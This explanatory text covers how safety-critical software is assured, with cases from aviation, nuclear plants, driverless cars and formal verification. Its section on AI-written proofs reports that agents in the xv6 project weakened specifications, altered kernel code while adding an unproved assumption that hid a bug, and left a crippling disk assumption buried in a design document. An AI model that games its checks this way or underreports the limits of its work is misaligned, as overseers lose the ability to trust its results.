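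In a simple version, the assessor starts with a probability θ that the program has no dangerous faults, in which case it will never fail dangerously. If it does have faults, the assessor claims to know nothing about the failure rate λ. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is

> [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(t₀ + t))] / [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λt₀)]

The method is conservative because the assessor then uses the value of λ that makes this chance smallest. The table compares the results with those of an assessor who starts with no opinion.

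| Further running without failure | No prior opinion | 50% confident of no faults | 95% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the test | 50% | 83% | 98.7% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | 60% | 96.4% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | 52% | 95.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that, with good prior assurance, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. The 96.4% in the second row is consistent with this rule, but most of it comes from the prior confidence. Before any testing, the assessor would have given the program at least a 95% chance of running that long without failure, because there was already a 95% chance that it had no faults. The test removes only a little over a quarter of the remaining doubt.

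Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the testing further with *bootstrapping*. An aircraft type needs about 10⁹ safe hours over its life, but only a few aircraft fly in the first year. If they fly 10⁵ hours between them, the tenfold rule requires 10⁴ hours of testing, which ten copies could complete in six weeks. A first year without failure then supports a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

This is a sensible way to introduce a dangerous technology, because a fault that appears early does so while few people are exposed to it. If the 95% is right, the risks across all the stages total no more than 5%. But the early passengers are still part of the test, and a rare enough fault may not appear until the fleet is large. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have worked out a formal version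 of bootstrapping for driverless vehicles.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

Bloomfield and Rushby say the prior must rest on all of the assurance work and the near-complete understanding it gives. They warn that systems built on machine learning may therefore not qualify.

Littlewood would ask how anyone can derive a probability from good development work. There is little data on how reliable the software from a given development process is, and any such data would describe the average product, not the next one. The zero-failure rule gives an idea of how much data the 95% would need. Showing from the record alone that at least 95% of programs made in a certain way have no dangerous faults would take about 3/0.05 = 60 such programs, all faultless. Few companies have made 60 comparable flight-control programs, and a clean service record would not prove that each was faultless.

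In practice the number comes from expert judgement. The safety of recent airliners suggests that experts can judge well, but Littlewood also cites a study in which physicists were consistently too sure of their measurements. If an assessor says 95% when 50% would be right, the calculated chance of surviving the next 10n hours rises from 60% to 96.4%, and the test results do little to reveal the mistake.

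More failure-free operation cannot make up for a weak prior. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a driverless-vehicle example that starts from 80% confidence. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, the cautious estimate is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from an earlier setting raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off because the prior assumptions cap it.

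### Sizewell B

The protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station is a nearly ideal candidate for statistical testing. Although it has about 100,000 lines of code, its safety task consists of separate demands that engineers can simulate, and its target was one failure in 10,000 demands rather than one in a billion hours.

Littlewood describes how assessors estimated how often the system would fail on demand. They had evidence about the development process, a large number of tests, and an automated analysis of the program text. The analysis was the largest of its kind at the time, but it could not handle some of the more complex code. The tests did not follow the pattern of real demands, so nobody could apply the zero-failure rule. The experts agreed that the evidence was too weak to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands but strong enough to support one in 1,000. A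 re-examination of the safety case for the whole plant, which also has a much simpler hard-wired backup, showed that one in 1,000 was sufficient.

After the plant received its licence, engineers ran a proper statistical test with about 46,000 demands, the number needed to show with 99% confidence that the system met its original target. Collecting the same evidence from real emergencies, at one a year, would have taken about 46,000 years.

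Prior confidence helps here, but not very much. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who is 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. Suppose this assessor also assumes that, if there are faults, the system fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, which is the hardest case to rule out. After 46,000 independent tests without failure, the probability that the system meets the target is

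> 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 99.6%

About 37,500 tests would have been enough for 99%, a saving of less than a fifth.

The weak point is the operational profile. There have been far fewer than 46,000 real reactor emergencies, so the simulated ones have to be based on engineers' ideas of how accidents develop. If the engineers overlook a type of accident, the tests will not include it, however many are run. Simulated demands may also be too similar to one another, in which case 46,000 tests provide less evidence than 46,000 independent ones would. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds cases where a longer run of successes eventually lowers the assessor's confidence, presumably because the assessor begins to suspect that the tests are repeating one another. This does not happen if the assessor has reason to think that the system may be free of faults.

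### The Boeing 787's 248 days

In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the software of the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit would then shut its generator down. Each aircraft has four main units. If they had all been switched on at the same time, they would all shut down together, in flight or not, and the aircraft would lose all its AC power. The figure of 248 days fits a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and has room for 2³¹ values:

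> 2³¹ / 100 seconds ≈ 248.6 days

If a manufacturer had tested a thousand of these units for 200 days each, every unit would have run without a failure and then failed seven weeks later. The zero-failure rule, applied to those 4.8 million hours of testing, would have put the failure rate below about one in 1.6 million hours with 95% confidence.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a failure is as likely in an hour on the first day as in an hour on the 249th. Butler and Finelli explicitly make the same assumption. They point out that if the chance of failure changes with time, testers have to measure it separately at each point in a mission, which takes even more testing. For the 787, the operational profile would have to include how long the power has been on.

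Bootstrapping might not have helped. Airlines normally cut the power during maintenance long before 248 days are up, so the early fleet could have flown for years without trouble. The danger would have come when an airline began leaving the power on for longer. The worst-case formula for prior confidence also assumes a constant failure rate, so it would have been just as misleading. A programmer who checked how large the counter could get would have found the fault quickly.

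### Driverless cars

Road traffic has a much higher accident rate than aviation, so the operator of a large fleet can learn something about its safety from experience alone. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, regardless of fault.

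| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

For injuries in general, these cars clearly do better than the average driver on such streets. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. The comparison includes some adjustment for crashes that people do not report to the police. But an independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

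The result for serious injuries is also convincing, even though the figures imply only three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 15% of the human rate, and even 15% would be a large improvement.

Waymo's safety evidence is stronger in some cities than in others. It lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, so by the zero-failure rule its true rate is probably below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the rule gives a limit of 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far in Atlanta without a serious crash.

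Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles to judge its rate of fatal accidents. At Bloomfield and Rushby's figure of about ten fatal accidents per billion miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show, under the zero-failure rule, that it is no worse than American drivers. It would need three billion such miles to show that it is ten times safer, and 30 billion to show that it is a hundred times safer. Quartz (2026) reported a total of over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding roughly 200 million a year. At that pace it would reach three billion in about 14 years and 30 billion in about 150, although a growing fleet would get there sooner.

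A real fleet will also be involved in some fatal crashes, and each one raises the number of miles required. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault would probably include this death, even though better driving software might not have prevented it.

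Waymo's cars also drove these miles under particular conditions. The company's comparison leaves out freeways, and its main cities get very little snow. Quartz mentions analysts' concern that the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo adds together the miles of all its software versions, which would be a problem for a "proven in use" claim about any one of them. The company defends this as normal in road safety research and says it evaluates each new version separately before release. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to find out whether the service has prevented injuries so far, but under the zero-failure rule, only the miles since the last update count for the version now on the road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes methods for carrying over some evidence from older versions,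 but they depend on assumptions, for example that the change was an improvement.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after reports that some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such a fault hardly affects an average over hundreds of millions of miles, because a car rarely comes to a closed ramp. For a road worker behind the barrier, the relevant figure is how often the cars fail to stop when they reach one.

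## Analysis that covers every possible execution

One calculation compares the size of the Boeing 787's counter with the longest time the power might stay on, and the result covers every flight. *Static analysis* tools automate this kind of reasoning. They examine a program without running it, and many work with whole sets of values instead of one value at a time.

### Interval analysis of a sensor reading

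The simplest useful set is an interval, defined by its lowest and highest values. Suppose a sensor sends a reading between 0 and 1,023 and a program turns it into a percentage. Each variable has 16 bits and can hold numbers up to 32,767.

| Step | Code | Range the analyser calculates | Values that can occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r ← sensor reading | 0 to 1,023 | 0 to 1,023 |
| 2 | if r > 1,000 then r ← 1,000 | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,000 |
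| 3 | scaled ← 100 × r | 0 to 100,000 | 0 to 100,000 |
| 4 | rest ← 1,000 − r | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,000 |
| 5 | total ← r + rest | 0 to 2,000 | always 1,000 |
| 6 | percent ← scaled ÷ total | Alarm: total may be 0 | 0 to 100 |

At step 2 the program can take two paths. Readings up to 1,000 stay as they are and larger ones become 1,000, so the analyser merges the results into "0 to 1,000". At step 3 the analyser multiplies both ends by 100 and raises an alarm, because 100,000 does not fit in 16 bits. This alarm is correct, since any reading of 328 or more causes an overflow. A tester who tried only low readings would have missed the overflow. Suppose the programmer gives "scaled" 32 bits and runs the analysis again.

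The only remaining alarm, a possible division by zero at step 6, is false. The values of r and rest always add up to 1,000, but the analyser keeps a separate range for each and does not record how they are related. Both ranges include 0, so it cannot rule out a sum of 0. A more elaborate analyser could also record that r + rest = 1,000, which would remove the alarm but require more computation.

Six small calculations covered all 1,024 readings. They would take no longer for a 32-bit sensor with four billion.

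Loops need an extra step so that the analyser doesn't have to work through every repetition. If a loop counts from 0 to a million in steps of 1, the analyser first calculates the counter's range as 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2. It soon tries "0 or more" instead and confirms that another round adds no new values. It can then use the loop's stopping condition to lower the upper limit to a million. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed *abstract interpretation*, the general theory behind such methods, in the 1970s. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks.

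The logic is simple. Let R be everything the program can do, A everything the analyser allows for, and U everything unsafe. Then

> if A contains all of R, and A and U have nothing in common, then R and U have nothing in common

*Over-approximation* means allowing for more executions than the program can actually have. An analysis is *sound* if it never misses a violation of the property it checks, given its stated assumptions.

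### Rice's theorem

No tool can be sound, free of false alarms and certain to finish on every program. Suppose a tool could decide whether any given program ever divides by zero. Take a program P that never does, and add a line at the end that divides by zero. The new program divides by zero exactly when P finishes, so the tool could decide whether P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program.

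In the early 1950s, Henry Rice extended the result to properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

A tool must therefore sometimes miss a violation, raise a false alarm or fail to give an answer. According to its website, Astrée, a sound analyser for control software, uses over-approximation in response to this "mathematical impossibility".

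Rice's theorem rules out a perfect analysis tool for all programs, but an engineer needs an answer about only one program and can write it in a style that a given tool handles well. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a tool could in principle check them all, though a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

### Model checking and machine-checked proof

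A *model checker* goes through all the states of a system or, more often, of a simplified model of it. It begins at the initial state and follows every possible step from each state it reaches, until it finds a violation or has no new states left.

Exhaustive analysis works especially well for timing faults. Suppose two tasks each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it and writing back the new value. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders. In two, one task finishes before the other starts, and the counter goes up by 2. In the other four, both tasks read the old value, and the counter goes up by only 1. On a real computer, the bad orders may be so rare that a tester never sees one. A model checker tries all six orders and prints the steps that lead to the failure.

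The number of states can grow very quickly. Twenty components with ten states each have up to 10²⁰ combinations. Modern tools can often handle this by describing huge sets of states with compact formulas, but engineers still have to leave out detail.

A model checker might have found the flaw behind Qantas Flight 72. If the model had allowed false readings to start and stop in any cycle, it would have checked two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, along with every other gap. But someone would first have had to include readings that jump back and forth in the model, and Airbus's requirements did not cover them.

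A mathematical proof can cover an infinite number of states. Suppose a program adds up temperature readings, each between 0 and 400, to calculate their average. An engineer wants to show that after i readings the sum is between 0 and 400i. This is true before the first reading, because the sum and i are both 0. If it is true after i readings, the next reading adds between 0 and 400, so it is still true after i + 1. Together, these two checks prove the claim for any number of readings. A claim that stays true throughout execution is called an *invariant*, and finding the right invariants is usually the hardest part of a proof.

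People make mistakes in long proofs, so engineers write them in a formal language that a *proof assistant* can check, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean. A fairly small part of the assistant, its kernel, checks every step, so the person or program that wrote the proof does not need to be trustworthy.

### Astrée and the Airbus A340

Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as overflows, divisions by zero and reads past the end of an array. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, point out that a C program's behaviour is undefined after such an error. Ruling out these errors is therefore the first step towards proving anything else about the program.

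In 2003, Astrée analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 and raised no alarms, which proved that the program had no run-time errors under the stated assumptions. The software had 130,000 lines in its first version and 250,000 in its second (Cousot, 2007). Such a proof takes a few hours of computation, according to Cousot, Cousot and colleagues.

Getting to zero alarms was essential. If 5% of the operations in a program of this size raised false alarms, engineers would need several years to clear them by hand and could easily dismiss a real error among them. Delmas and Souyris, both Airbus engineers, explain that reaching zero required the researchers to design the tool for one family of programs and its users to tune it further for each program.

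Flight-control programs are unusually easy to analyse. They repeat one cycle of reading sensors, calculating and sending commands, and they do not request extra memory as they run. The same analysis would produce far more false alarms on a web browser.

The proof depends on the values engineers enter for the range of each sensor and the longest time the program will run before a restart. Astrée uses that time to limit counters that go up by one in each cycle. For software like the 787's, it would warn about a counter that overflows after 248 days if an engineer entered a year, but not if the engineer entered ten hours.

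The proof also covers only run-time errors, so it does not rule out flaws like the one behind Flight 72, in which the flight-control computers carried out valid arithmetic on a false reading.

### The seL4 operating-system kernel

A *microkernel* is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of memory. If it works correctly, a fault in one program cannot corrupt another, so a critical program can share a computer with one that nobody has analysed. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* mentions an autonomous helicopter that relied on the seL4 microkernel for this separation.

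In 2009 the Trustworthy Systems group in Australia finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 kernel behaves as its specification describes. The group counts 8,700 lines of C in the kernel, and the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines long. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the verification took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took a little over two. Almost half of the 20 went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse.

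By the time proof work on the C code started, student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered 144 more. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places where someone had forgotten to update the code, but many could crash the system or let an attacker in. This is strong evidence that ordinary use and testing miss even simple mistakes.

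The team is unusually open about what it takes for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes these assumptions:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct.
- The 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as its model predicts, and the kernel manages the caches correctly.
- Devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

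The seL4 proof does not cover the case where a cosmic ray, like the solar radiation in the A320 incident, changes a bit in memory. The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, but on some processors a tool now checks the resulting machine code. The developers still run functional tests, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

### CompCert and random compiler testing

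A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that this took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) adds that the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. The guarantee does not apply to C programs with undefined behaviour, so CompCert works well alongside an analyser that rules out run-time errors.

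Around 2010, researchers at the University of Utah tested this guarantee. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random C programs and compared the results from several compilers. If the results differed, at least one compiler was wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the correct result beforehand. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in widely used compilers.

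Their early tests also found bugs in CompCert, but only in places the proof did not cover. Some were in the front end, the first stage of translation, which had no proof at the time. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction with a number too large for the space reserved for it. The proof did not rule this out because its model of the processor did not limit the number's size. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

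Testing with Csmith supported CompCert's proof. The team found bugs in the middle end, which rearranges programs to make them faster, of every compiler it tested except CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code errors. The team had spent about six CPU-years looking, according to a passage that the seL4 developers quote.

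### How long the program takes

Engineers also need an upper limit on a program's running time. The *worst-case execution time* is the longest time a program can take on a particular processor. To find an upper bound on this time, an analysis tool divides the program into stretches without branches, works out the most times each loop can repeat, calculates a maximum time for each stretch, and then looks for the slowest path through the program.

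Caches make this difficult. Suppose a loop runs 100 times and reads the same calibration value each time. A read takes 2 clock cycles if the value is in the cache and 50 if it is not. Someone who knows nothing about the state of the cache has to allow for

> 100 × 50 = 5,000 cycles

But the first read puts the value in the cache. If the tool can show that nothing else in the loop pushes it out, the bound falls to

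> 50 + 99 × 2 = 248 cycles

Such tools use abstract interpretation for this too, keeping track of which data must be in the cache whichever path the program took.

Measuring the loop could easily give a lower figure. If some earlier code in the test always happens to load the calibration value, the loop takes 200 cycles every time. Engineers often add a safety margin to the longest time they measure, but the margin is only a guess about how much the tests missed. Here, a margin of 20% would give 240 cycles, which is still too few.

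In a modern processor, pipelining makes an instruction's running time depend on its neighbours, because the processor starts on the next instructions before it has finished the current one. On some processors, finding a value in the cache can make the whole program slower, because the value arrives earlier and changes the order in which the processor carries out other work. A tool for such a processor has to follow both possibilities at each step instead of assuming the slower one, unless it can prove that one is always worse for the whole program.

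Airbus has used one such tool, aiT, on flight-control software for the A380. The tool needs an accurate model of the processor's timing, but chip manufacturers often keep the details secret.

### Processor cores that share memory

Most new processors have several cores, which run different programs at the same time but usually share memory. One program can therefore slow down another even if they never exchange data.

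Suppose four cores take turns to use a memory that spends 50 cycles on each request. A program that calculates for 100,000 cycles and makes 1,000 memory requests takes 150,000 cycles when it runs alone. If the other three cores always have a request waiting, each of its own requests can take 200 cycles:

> 100,000 + 1,000 × 200 = 300,000 cycles

The program now takes twice as long, although its code is unchanged. If access to the memory is not shared fairly, the delay may have no limit.

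Real slowdowns can be far worse. Michael Bechtel and Heechul Yun (2019) wrote programs designed to congest the shared cache of a popular embedded processor. The programs made another program, running on a separate core, take more than 300 times as long, even when each core had its own part of the cache. Ordinary software is unlikely to cause this by accident, but the result shows that a time measured on an otherwise idle processor may be far below the worst case.

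Aviation authorities published a position paper on multicore processors in 2016, and the FAA issued formal guidance, AC 20-193, in 2024. Under this guidance, manufacturers identify the *interference channels*, the shared parts of a processor through which one program can affect another, and show how they deal with each. If they show that the processor keeps programs apart in memory and time, they may test each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Otherwise, they determine the worst-case execution time by analysis and confirm it by testing with all the software running in its final configuration.

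These rules are sensible, but the last tests, like any measurement, may miss the worst case, in which the programs compete most heavily for memory. The bluntest solution is to switch off all but one core, which makes the timing much easier to analyse but wastes most of the processor.

### Wrong specifications and wrong models

A proof shows that a program meets its specification in a model of the machine. If the specification is wrong, a program that meets it will be wrong too. A proof that the original MCAS software met its specification would not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because the specification itself was flawed.

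Specifications can also be too weak. For example, a program that never trips the reactor satisfies the specification "The trip signal never goes out unless the rule is true." Such mistakes are common even among specialists. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited 161 programming problems that researchers use to measure how well AI systems write verified software. They judged 80 of the reference specifications arguably wrong, although the people who compiled the problems had accepted them all.

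A specification is usually easier to check than a program. When both are written in the same notation, seL4's specification is about a third as long as its C code. It also omits much of the code's intricate detail, so reviewers can concentrate on whether it describes what people need.

Models of hardware can be wrong in the same way, as CompCert's was, but engineers can test a model against real machines. These tests cannot cover every case, so they may miss errors in the model.

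The other old objection is that proof takes too much work. Proving seL4 correct took about nine times as much work as building it. One feature added later affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year. Aircraft makers already had an excellent verification record, so they had no strong reason to do this much extra work. Proof made the most sense for small programs that many systems depend on and that rarely change.

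### Proofs written by AI agents

AI has quickly changed how much work proofs take. In early 2024, GPT-4 could prove only about 27% of 340 selected theorems from the seL4 project. By autumn 2026, AI agents were writing proofs of whole operating systems.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes an MIT proof of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly and was not designed with proof in mind. Unlike seL4, it runs on several cores and includes a file system that has to survive power cuts. The proof covers the finished machine code, so it does not depend on the compiler, and it includes the start-up and assembly code that the seL4 proof left out.

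The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude, plus rented computers. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of Rocq, about 190 lines for each line of the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them. Even if both had worked on nothing else, they would have spent just over half a person-year, while seL4 took about 20 person-years. The two projects proved different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

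The project found 11 bugs in xv6. One was of a familiar kind, an overflow in the count of links to a file, which could crash the kernel. The project also found a mistake in the official model of RISC-V, the processor design that xv6 runs on.

Under one of the final theorems, a user who types a command to print "hello world" can see only those words or one of a few listed error messages, whatever the timing of the cores and whenever the power fails. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy this theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does respond. They have not proved that programs always make progress or that one program cannot learn another's secrets.

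The agents needed close supervision from two leading experts, who wrote more than 6,000 prompts. While trying to prove one function correct, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug it had not detected. Early in the project, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. The researchers then kept specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files the agents should not change.

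The researchers found a more serious problem near the end. Rocq had accepted a theorem that files survive a power cut, but the theorem assumed that the computer always restarted with a brand-new disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were complete. They then had the theorem corrected. If they hadn't asked, they could have announced a correctly proved result that had no practical value.

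They also compared their model of the computer with an emulator and two RISC-V processors. They ran 77 tests and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk always handled requests in order, but the emulator's disk could reorder them. They fixed the model and had the agents revise the affected proofs.

Other results cover much more software but prove less about it. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned each test into a claim about every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the programs will exit normally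 on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The work took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of Rocq and uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

These proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries, on a modelled RISC-V computer running one task at a time. A library could still give wrong answers without crashing, but many software attacks exploit the memory errors that the proofs rule out.

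Most personal computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers the complete run of a compiled Linux program on an x86 processor. Agents can also work with very little supervision. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated system that produced more than 1,200 theorems about three existing programs and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

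When AI agents write millions of lines that nobody reads, the proof checker has to be right. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have also found flaws in Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs. Lean's developers responded by adding four other kernels that can recheck a proof. Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved that it is logically consistent. A bug in the compiler that builds this kernel could still introduce errors, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. A wrong proof would now have to pass several independently built checkers.

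The work left to humans is increasingly deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. The xv6 project supports this, because its agents did well once the researchers had set a clear goal but spent days making little progress when they had not.

AI has also produced famous proofs in mathematics, but what they prove can be easier to understand than a theorem about software. In September 2026 Anthropic published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. SiliconANGLE reports that the proof is 13 million lines of Lean and took 11 days. The theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed for centuries on what it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) still recommends some tests before people rely on AI-written Lean code,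 but a reader can compare a short theorem with its formal version fairly easily. To understand exactly what the theorem about xv6's output means, a reader would need about 4,600 lines of definitions and another 21,000 that describe the processor. They would then have to decide whether a real computer matches that description.

Unlike a mathematical theorem, software also changes, and even a small edit to the xv6 kernel can move code in memory and break many of its proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times during the project. The agents typically repaired the proofs in 35 minutes, though the hardest update took more than 12 hours.

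## Existing software built without a safety process

Two experts supplied a specification for the AI agents that verified xv6, but most software that engineers would like to reuse has none. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, may want a touch screen, a network connection and a file system. Linux supports all three for free, but it also brings in millions of lines of code that were not written with patients in mind. Safety engineers call a component *pre-existing software* when they reuse it in a safety-related system it was not developed for.

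Pre-existing software often comes from an immature engineering process, one that lacks some or all of the following:

- stable requirements that state what the software must do
- traceability, so that a reader can follow each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it
- a record of faults, with the cause of each
- controlled change, so that anyone can find out what changed between two versions, why, and who checked it

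"Immature" refers to a project's records, not the skill of its programmers. Linux has highly skilled programmers and a complete history of its changes, but no formal requirements.

### What records add to a passed test

Suppose two companies sell the toy trip program that stores the temperature as a number from 0 to 255. Both copies have passed the same 10,000 tests, none of which used a reading above 250 degrees. The first company has only the program and the test results. The second also has a requirement that the program handle readings up to 400 degrees, and a link from that requirement to the line of code that stores the reading. A reviewer who follows the link will notice that 400 does not fit in the range 0 to 255.

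Once the company has made the number larger, the code treats every reading from 201 to 400 alike, so a test at 250 degrees is also evidence about 350. The same link therefore gives the reviewer grounds for confidence, which the first company's customers do not have.

Reviewers can use fault records to decide where to look. If nine of the last twelve faults were numeric overflows, the next may well be one too. An empty record is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that faults were not recorded.

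Records matter most when the software changes. Suppose a programmer rewrites the part of the trip program that keeps a log. If the change record shows that nothing else is different, and no trip requirement traces to the logging code, the old tests of the trip rule keep most of their value, though not all, because the new code could still tie up the processor. Without such records, the new version is a different program and testing has to start again. An assessor who needs a prior probability that a program has no faults also has to base it largely on such records.

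### Good processes and good products

Integrity levels depend heavily on how the software was developed, and Peter Ladkin thinks this is a weakness. He argues in *The Use of Formal Methods* that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal link between process methods and product quality. Quality also depends on how well people apply the methods. Suppose a standard recommends formal methods and a company has a summer intern do the proofs. The company can say it used formal methods, but the intern may have misread the requirements, or the team may have changed the design afterwards.

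Ladkin wants assessors to examine the product instead. Developers would have to write precise requirements and check them for contradictions and gaps. They would then have to show that the design meets the requirements, the source code meets the design, and the machine code matches the source. They would also have to show that run-time errors cannot contribute to a dangerous failure.

This is a good objection to box-ticking. The missing link between process and safety is also very hard to establish, because nobody will randomly assign airliner projects to good and bad processes. Companies with thorough processes also tend to have experienced staff and large test budgets, so their safety records show little about how much the process itself contributed.

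But an assessor can use the four kinds of record to pick a requirement, follow it to the code and the tests, and check whether the three agree. Ladkin's own demonstrations start from a requirements specification and hold only for an identifiable version of the program, so a team without requirements or change control could not produce them. Process therefore deserves little weight as a credential, but it matters a great deal because it produces evidence an assessor can check.

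### How standards admit pre-existing software

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has a category called "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. It includes older software without adequate development records. It also includes any generally available software that was not developed for a medical device, even if its origin is well known, so Linux in an infusion pump counts as SOUP.

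Where a failure could injure someone, the pump's maker has to state what the SOUP must do and what hardware and software it needs. The maker also records the exact version, checks the supplier's published list of known faults for anything that could contribute to a hazard, and plans how to handle updates. The maker does not have to reconstruct how the software was developed. This is a practical compromise, but the check will miss any fault the supplier has not published.

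IEC 61508-3, the part of IEC 61508 on software, offers three routes for pre-existing software that carries out all or part of a safety function:

| Route | What developers must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1S: compliant development | People followed the standard when they made the software | Usually too late for software that already exists |
| 2S: proven in use | A documented record of use, under the same or very similar conditions, makes dangerous systematic faults sufficiently unlikely | Few records are good enough |
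| 3S: assessment of non-compliant development | The software meets precise requirements for its new use, its unneeded functions do no harm, and someone has identified and dealt with the credible ways it could fail | Someone has to create the missing records afterwards |

On every route, users also need a safety manual that explains how to use the software safely.

Route 3S is the most honest option for much existing software, but someone who writes requirements for a finished program can easily describe what it does instead of what it should do. The program then necessarily meets its requirements, even where its behavior is wrong.

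### A "proven in use" claim for an operating system

The second route is tempting because popular software accumulates operating hours quickly. Assessors have told Ladkin that a sizeable number of developers just want to "put in the numbers" and read off an integrity level. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) examines a typical case. A client wants to use a real-time operating system for a safety function at SIL 3 and has logs of about 10⁸ hours in which that function never failed.

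The function runs continuously, so SIL 3 allows at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. By the zero-failure rule, 3 × 10⁷ hours would be enough for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10⁷ for 99%. The client has more than twice the hours needed for 99%.

Only hours of operation on the same version of the system count as evidence, and those hours are not separate trials. An operating system retains state from the moment it starts, so Ladkin and Littlewood treat everything from start-up to shutdown, including the timing of every input, as a single trial. If the logged machines ran for a year at a time, 10⁸ hours is only about 11,400 trials, and none of them provides evidence about a machine that stays on for two years.

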